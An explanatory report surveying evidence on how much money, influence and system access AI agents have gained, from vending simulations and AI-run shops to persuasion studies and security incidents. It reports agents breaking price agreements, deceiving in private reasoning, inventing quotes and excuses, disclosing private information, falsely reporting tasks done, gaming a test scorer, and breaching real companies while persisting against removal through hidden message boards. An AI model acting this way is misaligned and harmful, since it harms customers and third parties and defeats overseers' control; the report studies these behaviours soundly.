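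The agents soon tried to fix prices. They were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then cut its prices too. Sol then asked the management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 turned down another proposed price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, but also suggested that the three divide up the products, which the same law can forbid. Later it offered a truce in the price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable items. In total, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

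A price agreement gives each member some influence over what its rivals charge. The agents gained this influence easily but found it very hard to keep. This may have more to do with cartels than with the agents' skill, because any member can gain by secretly charging a cent less, and human cartels often collapse for the same reason. Nobody enforced the agreements either. Agents could complain to a management address, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

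Without being instructed to, Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This arrangement might have lasted longer, because a rival that relied on Opus 5 for stock would have had a continuing reason to obey. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar plan by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an earlier test. The model wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Both plans show some understanding of how businesses gain power over each other, but carrying them out is harder, since a rival with another supplier can refuse.

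It's less clear that bad behaviour made the agents richer. Opus 5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and ignored customers who were owed money. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, and in one run it reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring customers' emails. Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. That comes to about $109 a run, or roughly 1.5% of Sol's final balance, so honest refunds would have cost Opus 5 very little.

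Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more money in Andon's tests. Opus 4.8 fits this pattern. It earned less than earlier models, and Andon found none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in it. But Opus 4.8 also differs from those models in many other ways, any of which could explain its lower earnings. Testing whether ruthlessness increases earnings would require running the same model with and without an instruction to deal honestly.

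### Vending machines in real offices

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon ran Project Vend, in which a Claude model called Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius handled stock, prices and customer orders for several weeks. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other mistakes. Anthropic says Claudius also bought metal cubes at a customer's suggestion and sold them at a loss.

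By August 2025, Andon had expanded to seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives their total sales as just over $14,000 but includes no profit figure. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers. People did the physical work, such as restocking, and Andon charged the agents a fee for it. Conditions were unusually favorable for a shop, with hundreds of potential customers in the building who were interested in AI.

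The Anthropic machine improved a lot. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring".

In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* had one AI agent run a vending kiosk in its offices and another act as the business's chief executive, with $1,000 to start. According to Futurism, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters at the paper set out to manipulate the kiosk agent and talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

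The job was much the same in both offices, so they are useful to compare. An agent that can run a profitable machine among cooperative colleagues may lose everything to people who are trying to trick it, and no one could predict this from its earlier accounts. The second agent was supposed to supervise the first but didn't prevent the loss.

The reporters' attack arguably exploited a weakness in the harness, since a till that refused to sell anything below cost would have stopped most of the giveaways, whatever the agent said. Such safeguards could make the agent safer for a company to use. They would be less help to an agent trying to gain influence more generally, because it would constantly meet people who want its money, and a rule written in advance can only block tricks that someone has already thought of.

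### A shop in San Francisco

Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood and gave Luna, an agent built on Claude models, the job of opening a shop there and making a profit. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

Luna did much of the setup well. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Luna advertised jobs, held about 20 video interviews with its camera off, and rejected science students who had no retail experience. Luna also registered the shop for rubbish collection and arranged a security system. Shortly after the opening, it predicted a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders said this was unlikely.

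The choice of stock was much worse. When a *New York Times* reporter visited in April, the windows were empty and nothing had a price tag. The report, carried by the Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), lists four copies of a book about mushrooms, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, and many candles. In September a reporter from the local news site SFGate found similar stock and no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

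After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its $100,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Running the AI had cost about $20,000. Cheaper AI wouldn't have made the shop profitable, because five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly twice the revenue.

The real loss is probably larger than $40,000. If the shop began with $100,000, took in $20,000 and has $60,000 left, it has spent about $60,000. Rent and AI account for $57,500 of that, which would leave $2,500 for all of its stock and five months of wages, so Andon must be paying some of these bills from outside Luna's budget.

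Luna's record as a manager is mixed. Staff liked its flexibility about time off, and one clerk called it a "decent manager". But it did nothing when one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, because it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon eventually prompted it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and Andon's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, it logged "no issue" after an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late.

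People at Andon also helped run the shop. They formally employ the staff, guarantee their pay and use software that raises an alarm when Luna breaks its instructions. They also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees looked out for their own rights. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that it was almost as though he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

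Some journalists doubt that the shop is a serious test. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing for Andon. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop more favorably, as both a business and a social experiment to find out whether a model can run a business.

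### A café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent named Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Mona started well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Early reports on the café's performance differed depending on which figures they used. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a favourable account of the first two weeks. At about the same time, Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) cited Associated Press figures of $5,700 in sales and more than $16,000 of the budget spent. Part of that money went on setting up the café, so the spending didn't yet show that the business was failing.

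Mona's ordering was a clearer sign of trouble. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Andon says Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

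Hanna Petersson of Andon blamed the model's limited context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona forgets making it. That would explain repeat purchases, which better notes might prevent. It doesn't explain the mistake with the eggs, which Mona could have avoided by asking what equipment the kitchen had.

By November Andon had moved Mona to an OpenAI model, and the café still wasn't making a profit. The Vietnamese site Kenh14 reports that Mona had by then stopped buying pastries and fresh food. In the summer it had noticed that unsold pastries were going to waste, and it responded by selling only one food, a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) quotes a barista who watched office workers and families come in at lunchtime, ask for food and leave. Customers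 could complain to Mona through a telephone on the wall, but Mona only repeated the opening hours.

This is a good example of an agent improving a number at the expense of the business. Waste fell to almost nothing, but customers had almost no reason to visit. A human owner could make the same decision for a week, but would probably notice customers walking out. Mona's records showed unsold pastries but not customers who left without buying anything.

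*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. Ten sales at $10 each would bring in $100, compared with over $200 a day in the first few weeks. Some of the early customers may have come out of curiosity, and the weather was better in May, so Mona's decisions probably don't explain the whole decline.

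### The founders' claims

Andon's founders describe the results more favourably. In June 2026, a year after the first vending machine, Petersson told Fortune, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He also said that agents were hiring staff, managing supply chains and passing labour inspections with no human making decisions. He advised large companies to build an AI-run shadow copy of themselves to find out how close they were to being replaceable.

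The first claim, about vending machines, may well be true of a machine in a friendly office, but it is hard to square with Andon's own estimate that good play in the simulation would earn more than five times the record score. The claim about human decision-makers is harder to accept, since a business with an agent in charge can pass an inspection partly because people are checking the agent's work. Andon's staff prompted Luna to reconsider the employee who had been late, reviewed and carried out the dismissal, and corrected Luna's mistakes about labour law.

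In September Andon launched Pion, a platform on which customers can hand a business over to agents equipped with email, a telephone, bank access, a web browser and computers. Andon says Pion can run any company with full autonomy, though it is still a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives Andon a commercial reason to portray its agents as capable. Andon also tests models for AI developers, and it benefits from finding alarming behaviour that the developers missed. Neither interest explains why Andon publicised the eggs and the forgotten attendance policy, so its reports of specific failures are probably more trustworthy than its general claims of success.

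Pion may matter more for influence than the shops do. If many owners hand over their bank accounts and email to agents, the agents will have a lot of delegated influence whether or not they run the businesses well.

### Trading with real money

Trading avoids many of the difficulties of running a shop, because it involves no staff, inventory or walk-in customers. In October 2025 the company Nof1 started Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks, using contracts that let them bet with borrowed funds. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model gained about 5%. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than 60% of its stake.

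Much stronger models have appeared since, so these losses are weak evidence about today's agents. Qwen's gain is weak evidence too, because a single account over a few weeks is too little data to separate skill from luck. The contest does show that access to a live market isn't enough to make money, since every model could place trades without help and most of them lost money quickly.

### Why agents do better in simulation

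In July 2026 the best agent turned $500 into more than $11,000 in a simulated year, while Luna, an agent running a shop in San Francisco on a related model, was losing thousands of dollars a month. One reason for the difference is that the simulation's designers had already made most of the hard decisions. The simulated customers want drinks from the vending machine, and a program determines how they respond to prices, so the agent only has to find good suppliers and set sensible prices. Luna had to decide what kind of shop a neighbourhood would want, and ordering stock competently doesn't make up for choosing products that nobody wants to buy.

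The simulated agent also gets everything it needs to know as text. In a real café, much of the important information is visible but not written down, such as a missing stove, an empty display case, or a family that has just walked out. An agent learns these things only if someone tells it or it thinks to ask. Cameras help less than one might expect, as the electrical cover example shows. Better vision and better notes would both reduce these failures, and both seem achievable.

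In the real businesses, the agents did well at short tasks with a clear end, such as getting a permit, opening an account with a wholesaler and advertising a job. The people they deal with in these tasks, such as permit office staff, will usually point out what is missing from an application. Deciding how much bread to buy is an ongoing task, and nobody at the bakery will tell the agent that yesterday's loaves didn't sell. Agents are therefore much better at opening a business than at running one, and enthusiastic reports from the first few weeks mostly cover the opening.

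But the real businesses are also poor evidence that agents can't make money. Each is a single attempt, and many new shops run by people lose money in their first months. Nobody gave a human manager the same budget and a similar lease nearby to provide a baseline for Luna or Mona. Without one, it's unclear whether Luna chose badly or whether a small gift shop at that rent would have failed under any manager. Both businesses also attracted visitors who came because of the AI, which would have raised their sales.

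The difference matters more for holding influence than for earning a little money. In the simulation, an agent that ends the year with cash in the bank has succeeded by its own efforts. In San Francisco and Stockholm, Andon supplied the money, and Luna could keep making decisions through months of losses only because Andon covered them. An ordinary owner might have replaced Luna by the summer. An agent whose business covered its own rent, wages and AI costs would be in a somewhat stronger position, because the owner would lose income by closing the business. Luna and Mona haven't come close to this, so nobody yet knows what an owner would do with an agent that was both profitable and hard to control.

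## How much can agents influence people and institutions?

An agent that can't make a profit might still stay in charge if it can persuade its owner to keep it there. Persuasion could also get it other people's money, passwords or votes. There is now strong evidence that AI models can change people's minds in a single conversation. There is much weaker evidence that they can change what organisations do, or keep their influence over anyone for long.

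### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI persuasion with that of skilled humans. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, which let the researchers subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

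The AI models moved people by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

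All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores barely improved, and the change could have been due to chance. The best individual human was still an estimated four points below the AI's average.

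The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuasiveness correlated strongly with the number of claims and less strongly with the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing when their partner made things up. The AI's lead might therefore shrink in spoken conversation, or with people who don't read long messages. But even with the limits, the AI was as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and a model can hold thousands of conversations at once.

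The fourth experiment tested whether people would give money to charity. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is an effect on behaviour, but only £1 was at stake, and participants had only just received it.

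In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the policy experiments, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those who had been asked for donations got a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how they used it. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it is the best evidence on how long such effects last, because earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion stopped after one or two months.

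A lasting shift of 1.9 points could matter in a close contest if an agent reached enough people. If it held such conversations with one voter in ten, the lasting shift would average about 0.2 points across the electorate. Getting voters into these conversations might be the hardest part. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited and paid their participants and chose what the AI would argue for, so the experiments tested only the last stage, persuasion.

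An agent called ColonistOne had to find its own audience. According to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, it emailed journalists and academics 2,150 times between June and September 2026, asking whether it had discovered anything new in their fields. About 60 researchers replied, some angrily or to tell it not to write again. A human stranger who sent that many emails might not have done better, but an agent with a reply rate of around 3% can't count on people giving it 14 minutes of their attention.

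### Steering an expert's work

An agent that someone already uses for their job doesn't have this problem. In October 2026, three researchers at Anthropic, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, published an experiment on how far such an agent can steer an expert. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, fifty analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand it. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. One choice, according to The Insider, was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost.

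For each choice, the researchers randomly picked which option the agent would argue for, without telling the analysts. The agent wasn't allowed to mislead anyone, and it had to change its position if the data went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's randomly chosen option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly half expected if the agent had no influence. Some analysts had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, so most of the switching was due to the agent.

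Many of them didn't seem to notice the agent's influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

The agent had much less influence on that final recommendation, which was the decision that mattered most. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. With only 50 analysts, this 18-point difference could easily be chance. For the choices about method, the difference was about 72 points. On average, analysts picked a given option about 86% of the time when the agent argued for it and 14% of the time when it argued for the alternative.

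The researchers' explanation is that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold that the programme had to meet. This is plausible, because it is easier to persuade an analyst to use either of two reasonable measures than to persuade them that a number above the threshold is below it.

The 86% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. The experiment also covered only one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Following the agent may have been sensible, since both options were defensible and an analyst lost little by agreeing. Three of the 50 analysts made serious errors of method, compared with six of another 11 who chose to work without AI, although those 11 had less experience. Experts who defer to a competent assistant on close calls save time, but they also give the assistant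 influence.

### Asking for a refund

Agents had much less success with organisations in an experiment by Matilda Glynn-Henley, an independent AI safety researcher, which the testing company Vals AI published in October 2026. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes the set-up. A fictional passenger had a £350 ticket from London to Glasgow for a train that the operator cancelled. She asked her AI agent for help a week after the 28-day deadline for claiming a refund. She told it to try everything and said she wouldn't do anything herself. Six agents, each built on a different model, had up to 12 simulated weeks to get the money.

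None of them did. An agent built on Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 days, including 50 to the office of one member of parliament. Claude Opus 5.5 sent only eight in that time. Claude Fable 5.1 found a private email about the passenger's ill mother, told five organisations about the illness, and gave it as the reason for the late claim, although the passenger had never said it was. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses for why the passenger couldn't complete the bank's identity checks. GPT-6 Astra asked the rail regulator and some free legal clinics for advice. Together the agents sent the bank 152 messages, but the bank never opened a dispute.

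The experiment is better evidence of how agents behave when they are stuck than of what they can achieve. Another AI model wrote all the replies, so no real bank or railway company was involved. The Russian site iXBT lists further limits in *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет*. Each model had only one run, so a ranking of the six would mean little. The software automatically prompted the agents to continue after they had stopped, and the simulated recipients answered quickly, both of which could have increased the number of messages. Vals AI called the task the "impossible refund", and a simulated bank that never grants a refund can't show how often a real one would. Nobody gave the same task to a human assistant for comparison.

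Agents have recovered money from real companies. In CBS News's *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a San Francisco woman says an agent recovered $250 for her by returning online purchases, and another user got $60 from a legal settlement. But both users were already entitled to the money, and their agent could call on human staff when a website blocked it. Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have responded to agents by banning them from making transactions for customers.

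### Why organisations are harder to move

In the persuasion experiments, the person reading the messages also made the decision. They could change their opinion immediately, without losing anything or needing anyone else to agree. In organisations, the person being persuaded often can't make the decision. If a bank doesn't let its clerks open a dispute without an identity check, making a clerk feel sorry for a customer achieves very little.

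Organisations also keep records. Gemini first claimed that the passenger was abroad and later that she was somewhere remote with poor telephone reception. Either story might convince a person who heard it once, but a bank with both on file can compare them. An organisation can also usually keep refusing for as long as it likes, even if that means leaving the 152nd message unanswered, while a person may give in just to end the conversation.

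Writing a lot helped the AI win arguments, but it can backfire with an institution. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, a summary of reporting by the Guardian, quotes a caseworker who thinks AI had some part in about half of the emails her MP's office receives. The head of an association of local government lawyers says a typical complaint was once about two pages long and is now ten times longer. In response, another MP's office has stopped replying to automated campaigns, and ombudsmen are limiting the length of complaints. Some of the alarm may be excessive, since Transport for London's record number of information requests was only 5% above the previous record.

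*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, from the research organisation GovAI, collects 84 potential cases of such flooding in 11 jurisdictions. Most involve language models producing text cheaply, and few would require a capable agent. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, and that Claude sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an internal test. These incidents affected institutions, but an effect isn't influence if the sender wanted a parking fine cancelled and only made the queue longer. Flooding a planning office with objections, however, might work for someone who wants to delay its decision.

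An agent probably has a better chance of influencing an organisation from the inside, as an adviser to someone with authority. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment let the agent shape how they measured the programme, and an organisation's rules offer little protection when applied to numbers that already reflect an agent's preferences. The threshold limited the agent's influence because someone else had set it, and it would offer less protection if analysts also asked the agent where to set it.

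Influence of this kind could also spread widely, because one model may advise thousands of teams. If it prefers the same method everywhere, many apparently independent analyses could lean in the same direction. Herdağdelen and his co-authors warn that such preferences could affect important policy decisions even though nobody chose the preferences. This has not yet been shown, and their experiment had no board, auditor or rival analyst to challenge the recommendation, as real organisations often do.

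### People can influence agents too

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate a group of agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each had an owner, an email account, a memory that persisted between conversations and its own virtual computer, on which it could run any command. They also had access to Discord, a chat service where people other than their owners could talk to them.

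In the first case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, and Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Natalie confirmed when asked, and Ash carried out the reset and lost access to its mail. She had no authority over Ash, but she had persuaded it to destroy access that its owner had given it. Ash also hadn't properly checked whether the password was gone.

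Other agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information or fell for false identities. Some reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. These cases don't show how often agents are vulnerable, because the researchers were looking for examples and didn't try to estimate a rate. Some of their attacks failed. They also ignored the software's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly, so a more careful owner could have prevented some of the damage.

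Still, an agent seeking influence would have to deal with untrusted people, like the reporters who emptied the *Wall Street Journal*'s kiosk, and being persuasive may not help it resist persuasion. In an MIT Media Lab experiment reported by PsyPost, AI models played a game of finding hidden prizes. Misleading nudges, such as a highlighted or suggested option, swayed the models far more than they swayed people.

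The agents in *Agents of Chaos* also showed little initiative. The software let them schedule tasks for themselves and work towards a goal over several days, but they rarely did so. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Agents like these would probably have needed instructions about whom to influence.

### Influence that lasts

Changing one opinion for ten months is a fairly small influence. A trusted doctor or party leader has much more, because they can keep making new requests and people will often agree, even if they have to give something up and others advise against it. An agent that could do the same would have lasting influence over people.

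No study discussed here has measured this. The policy follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a single opinion persisted. Their donation follow-up came closer because it involved a new decision with new money, and it found no detectable effect. But the AI didn't come back to ask again, so the result shows only that the effect of the first conversation had worn off. A second conversation might have worked as well as the first, or better, or participants might have grown tired of it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research. Anthropic's analysts mostly finished in about an hour, and nobody tested whether they would trust the agent more or less on the next project.

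Anthropic has also analysed real conversations for signs that its models distort what users believe, value or do. It says the models' influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. Such an analysis can identify worrying conversations, but researchers would need to stay in touch with users to find out whether they still follow the model's advice months later.

The most suggestive case of lasting influence is an anecdote. Jack Parnell, the developer who created ColonistOne, pays $80 to $100 a month to run it. He calls the agent "him" and says he has built up a relationship and trust with it since February and would be heartbroken to shut it down. When a professor complained to Parnell about the agent's emails, ColonistOne wrote to the professor to criticise how they had escalated the matter. Parnell can still switch the agent off, so its influence remains delegated. But his attachment,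 which the agent gained without having to win an argument, makes him less likely to do so.

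## How much access to computer systems have agents gained and kept?

An agent that could rent its own computers and copy itself onto them would be much harder to switch off than ColonistOne. In 2023, METR tested how close agents were to doing this. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's combined ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new computers, and change approach when a strategy fails.

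The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude model, and gave each 12 tasks. One of the simplest was to find a password in a computer's files. The hardest included tricking a student (who had consented) into giving up login details, and retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but got stuck when something went wrong. In the login task, one agent researched a different person with the same name. When an agent refused, a tester rewrote the refusal as an agreement, so unwillingness doesn't explain the failures.

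Kinniment and colleagues expected that any agent able to replicate in the real world could do most or all of the 12 tasks. They concluded that the agents they tested were far from being able to replicate, but they didn't think their tests could rule out this ability in the next generation of models.

Replication would mostly help an agent keep influence. If each copy had a 50% chance of surviving the month, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten copies survived. This assumes that defenders find each copy separately. If finding one copy shows them how to find the rest, ten copies might be little safer than one.

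The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later reported that success rates on the component skills of self-replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. To replicate, however, an agent needs all of these skills in the same run. If replication took four steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. If it almost always failed at one of the steps, that figure would fall to nearly zero.

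AISI has also tested agents on a complete 32-step attack against a simulated network. Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version in 6 of 10, though ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. If every step were equally difficult, the success rate per step would have risen only from 96.3% to 98.4%. These results are probably out of date, because AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page of news headlines, lists a later report that OpenAI models passed what may be the hardest British cybersecurity test. Simulated attacks are also poor evidence about whether agents can keep access, because the run ends once the agent has finished.

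### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. In the test, agents look for software weaknesses to retrieve a hidden answer. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

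The agents were trying to get a passing score. According to Greenblatt (2026), whose organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the incident with METR, within four hours they had a cheat that got the answer to every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting the cheat, because they had concluded from material they found online that the scorer would also check how they had reached the answer. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, OpenAI's own scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

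According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators instead thought the agents were looking for reference solutions to the test. On either interpretation, the agents had no use for Hugging Face beyond the test.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets. They also obtained credentials for several internal services and administrator-level control over parts of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests. The agents were active in its systems for about two and a half days.

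Agents held some kind of unauthorised access inside OpenAI for much longer, nearly eight weeks with interruptions. The first note on an unauthorised message board dates from 12 May, during training, and an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this at the time, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand its significance. By 8 July they had removed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. The same day, agents regained internet access and created a new board. Their activity continued until 19 July, when a security alert led to an investigation and the company began stopping the test. By then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

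This is the best evidence so far that agents can keep access when someone tries to remove it. But the staff who rebuilt the service were dealing with an outage and a security flaw, and didn't know they were facing a group of cooperating agents. Better-informed defenders might have done much more.

The group could also keep access for longer than any of its members. When the agent that created a message board ran low on computing power, it handed its accumulated work to a newer agent that had more, which then assigned jobs to others. Such handovers partly get around the limit that each agent's run eventually ends.

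Some agents influenced others, but not reliably. One asked the group to wait while it prepared the next stage of the attack, and others waited. Another hesitated over an action because it was unauthorised, but went ahead after a fellow agent approved it and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents ignored requests to pause, some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

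When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials that the agents had used, Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI stopped the runs and quarantined the model that was mainly responsible.

OpenAI had supplied most of what the agents needed. They used a very large amount of its computing power and ran with weaker safeguards than its public products. For this test, OpenAI also hadn't switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT harness and instructions could make the agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That figure measures how often the agents try, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that they can carry out such attacks.

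### Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network and told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, they did have access. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses.

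The three models gained different amounts of access and stopped for different reasons:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before an automatic security check removed it. One of the systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
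- An unreleased research model got into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and ended the attack by itself.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a success rate, because the model probably had no reason to attack a real company in most of the other runs. A count of failed attempts would be more useful.

It is also unclear how long the access lasted. The earliest incidents date from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact by late July hadn't noticed anything. Some of the stolen credentials may have worked throughout that period, but the runs had finished, so the models could no longer use them to influence anything.

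Mythos 5 was much worse at getting money than at breaking into a company's systems. It needed a phone number to open an account, tried several ways to raise the money for one, and failed each time, so it found a free alternative. This is only one run, but the failure matters because making money was the first ability on METR's list in 2023, and an agent that can't pay for a phone number can't rent computers either.

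### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case from the same month. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they weren't independent.

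The agents were trying to complete the challenge, which involved breaking into a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer, who reviews changes to the project. The maintainer refused. Other attempts to deceive people also failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

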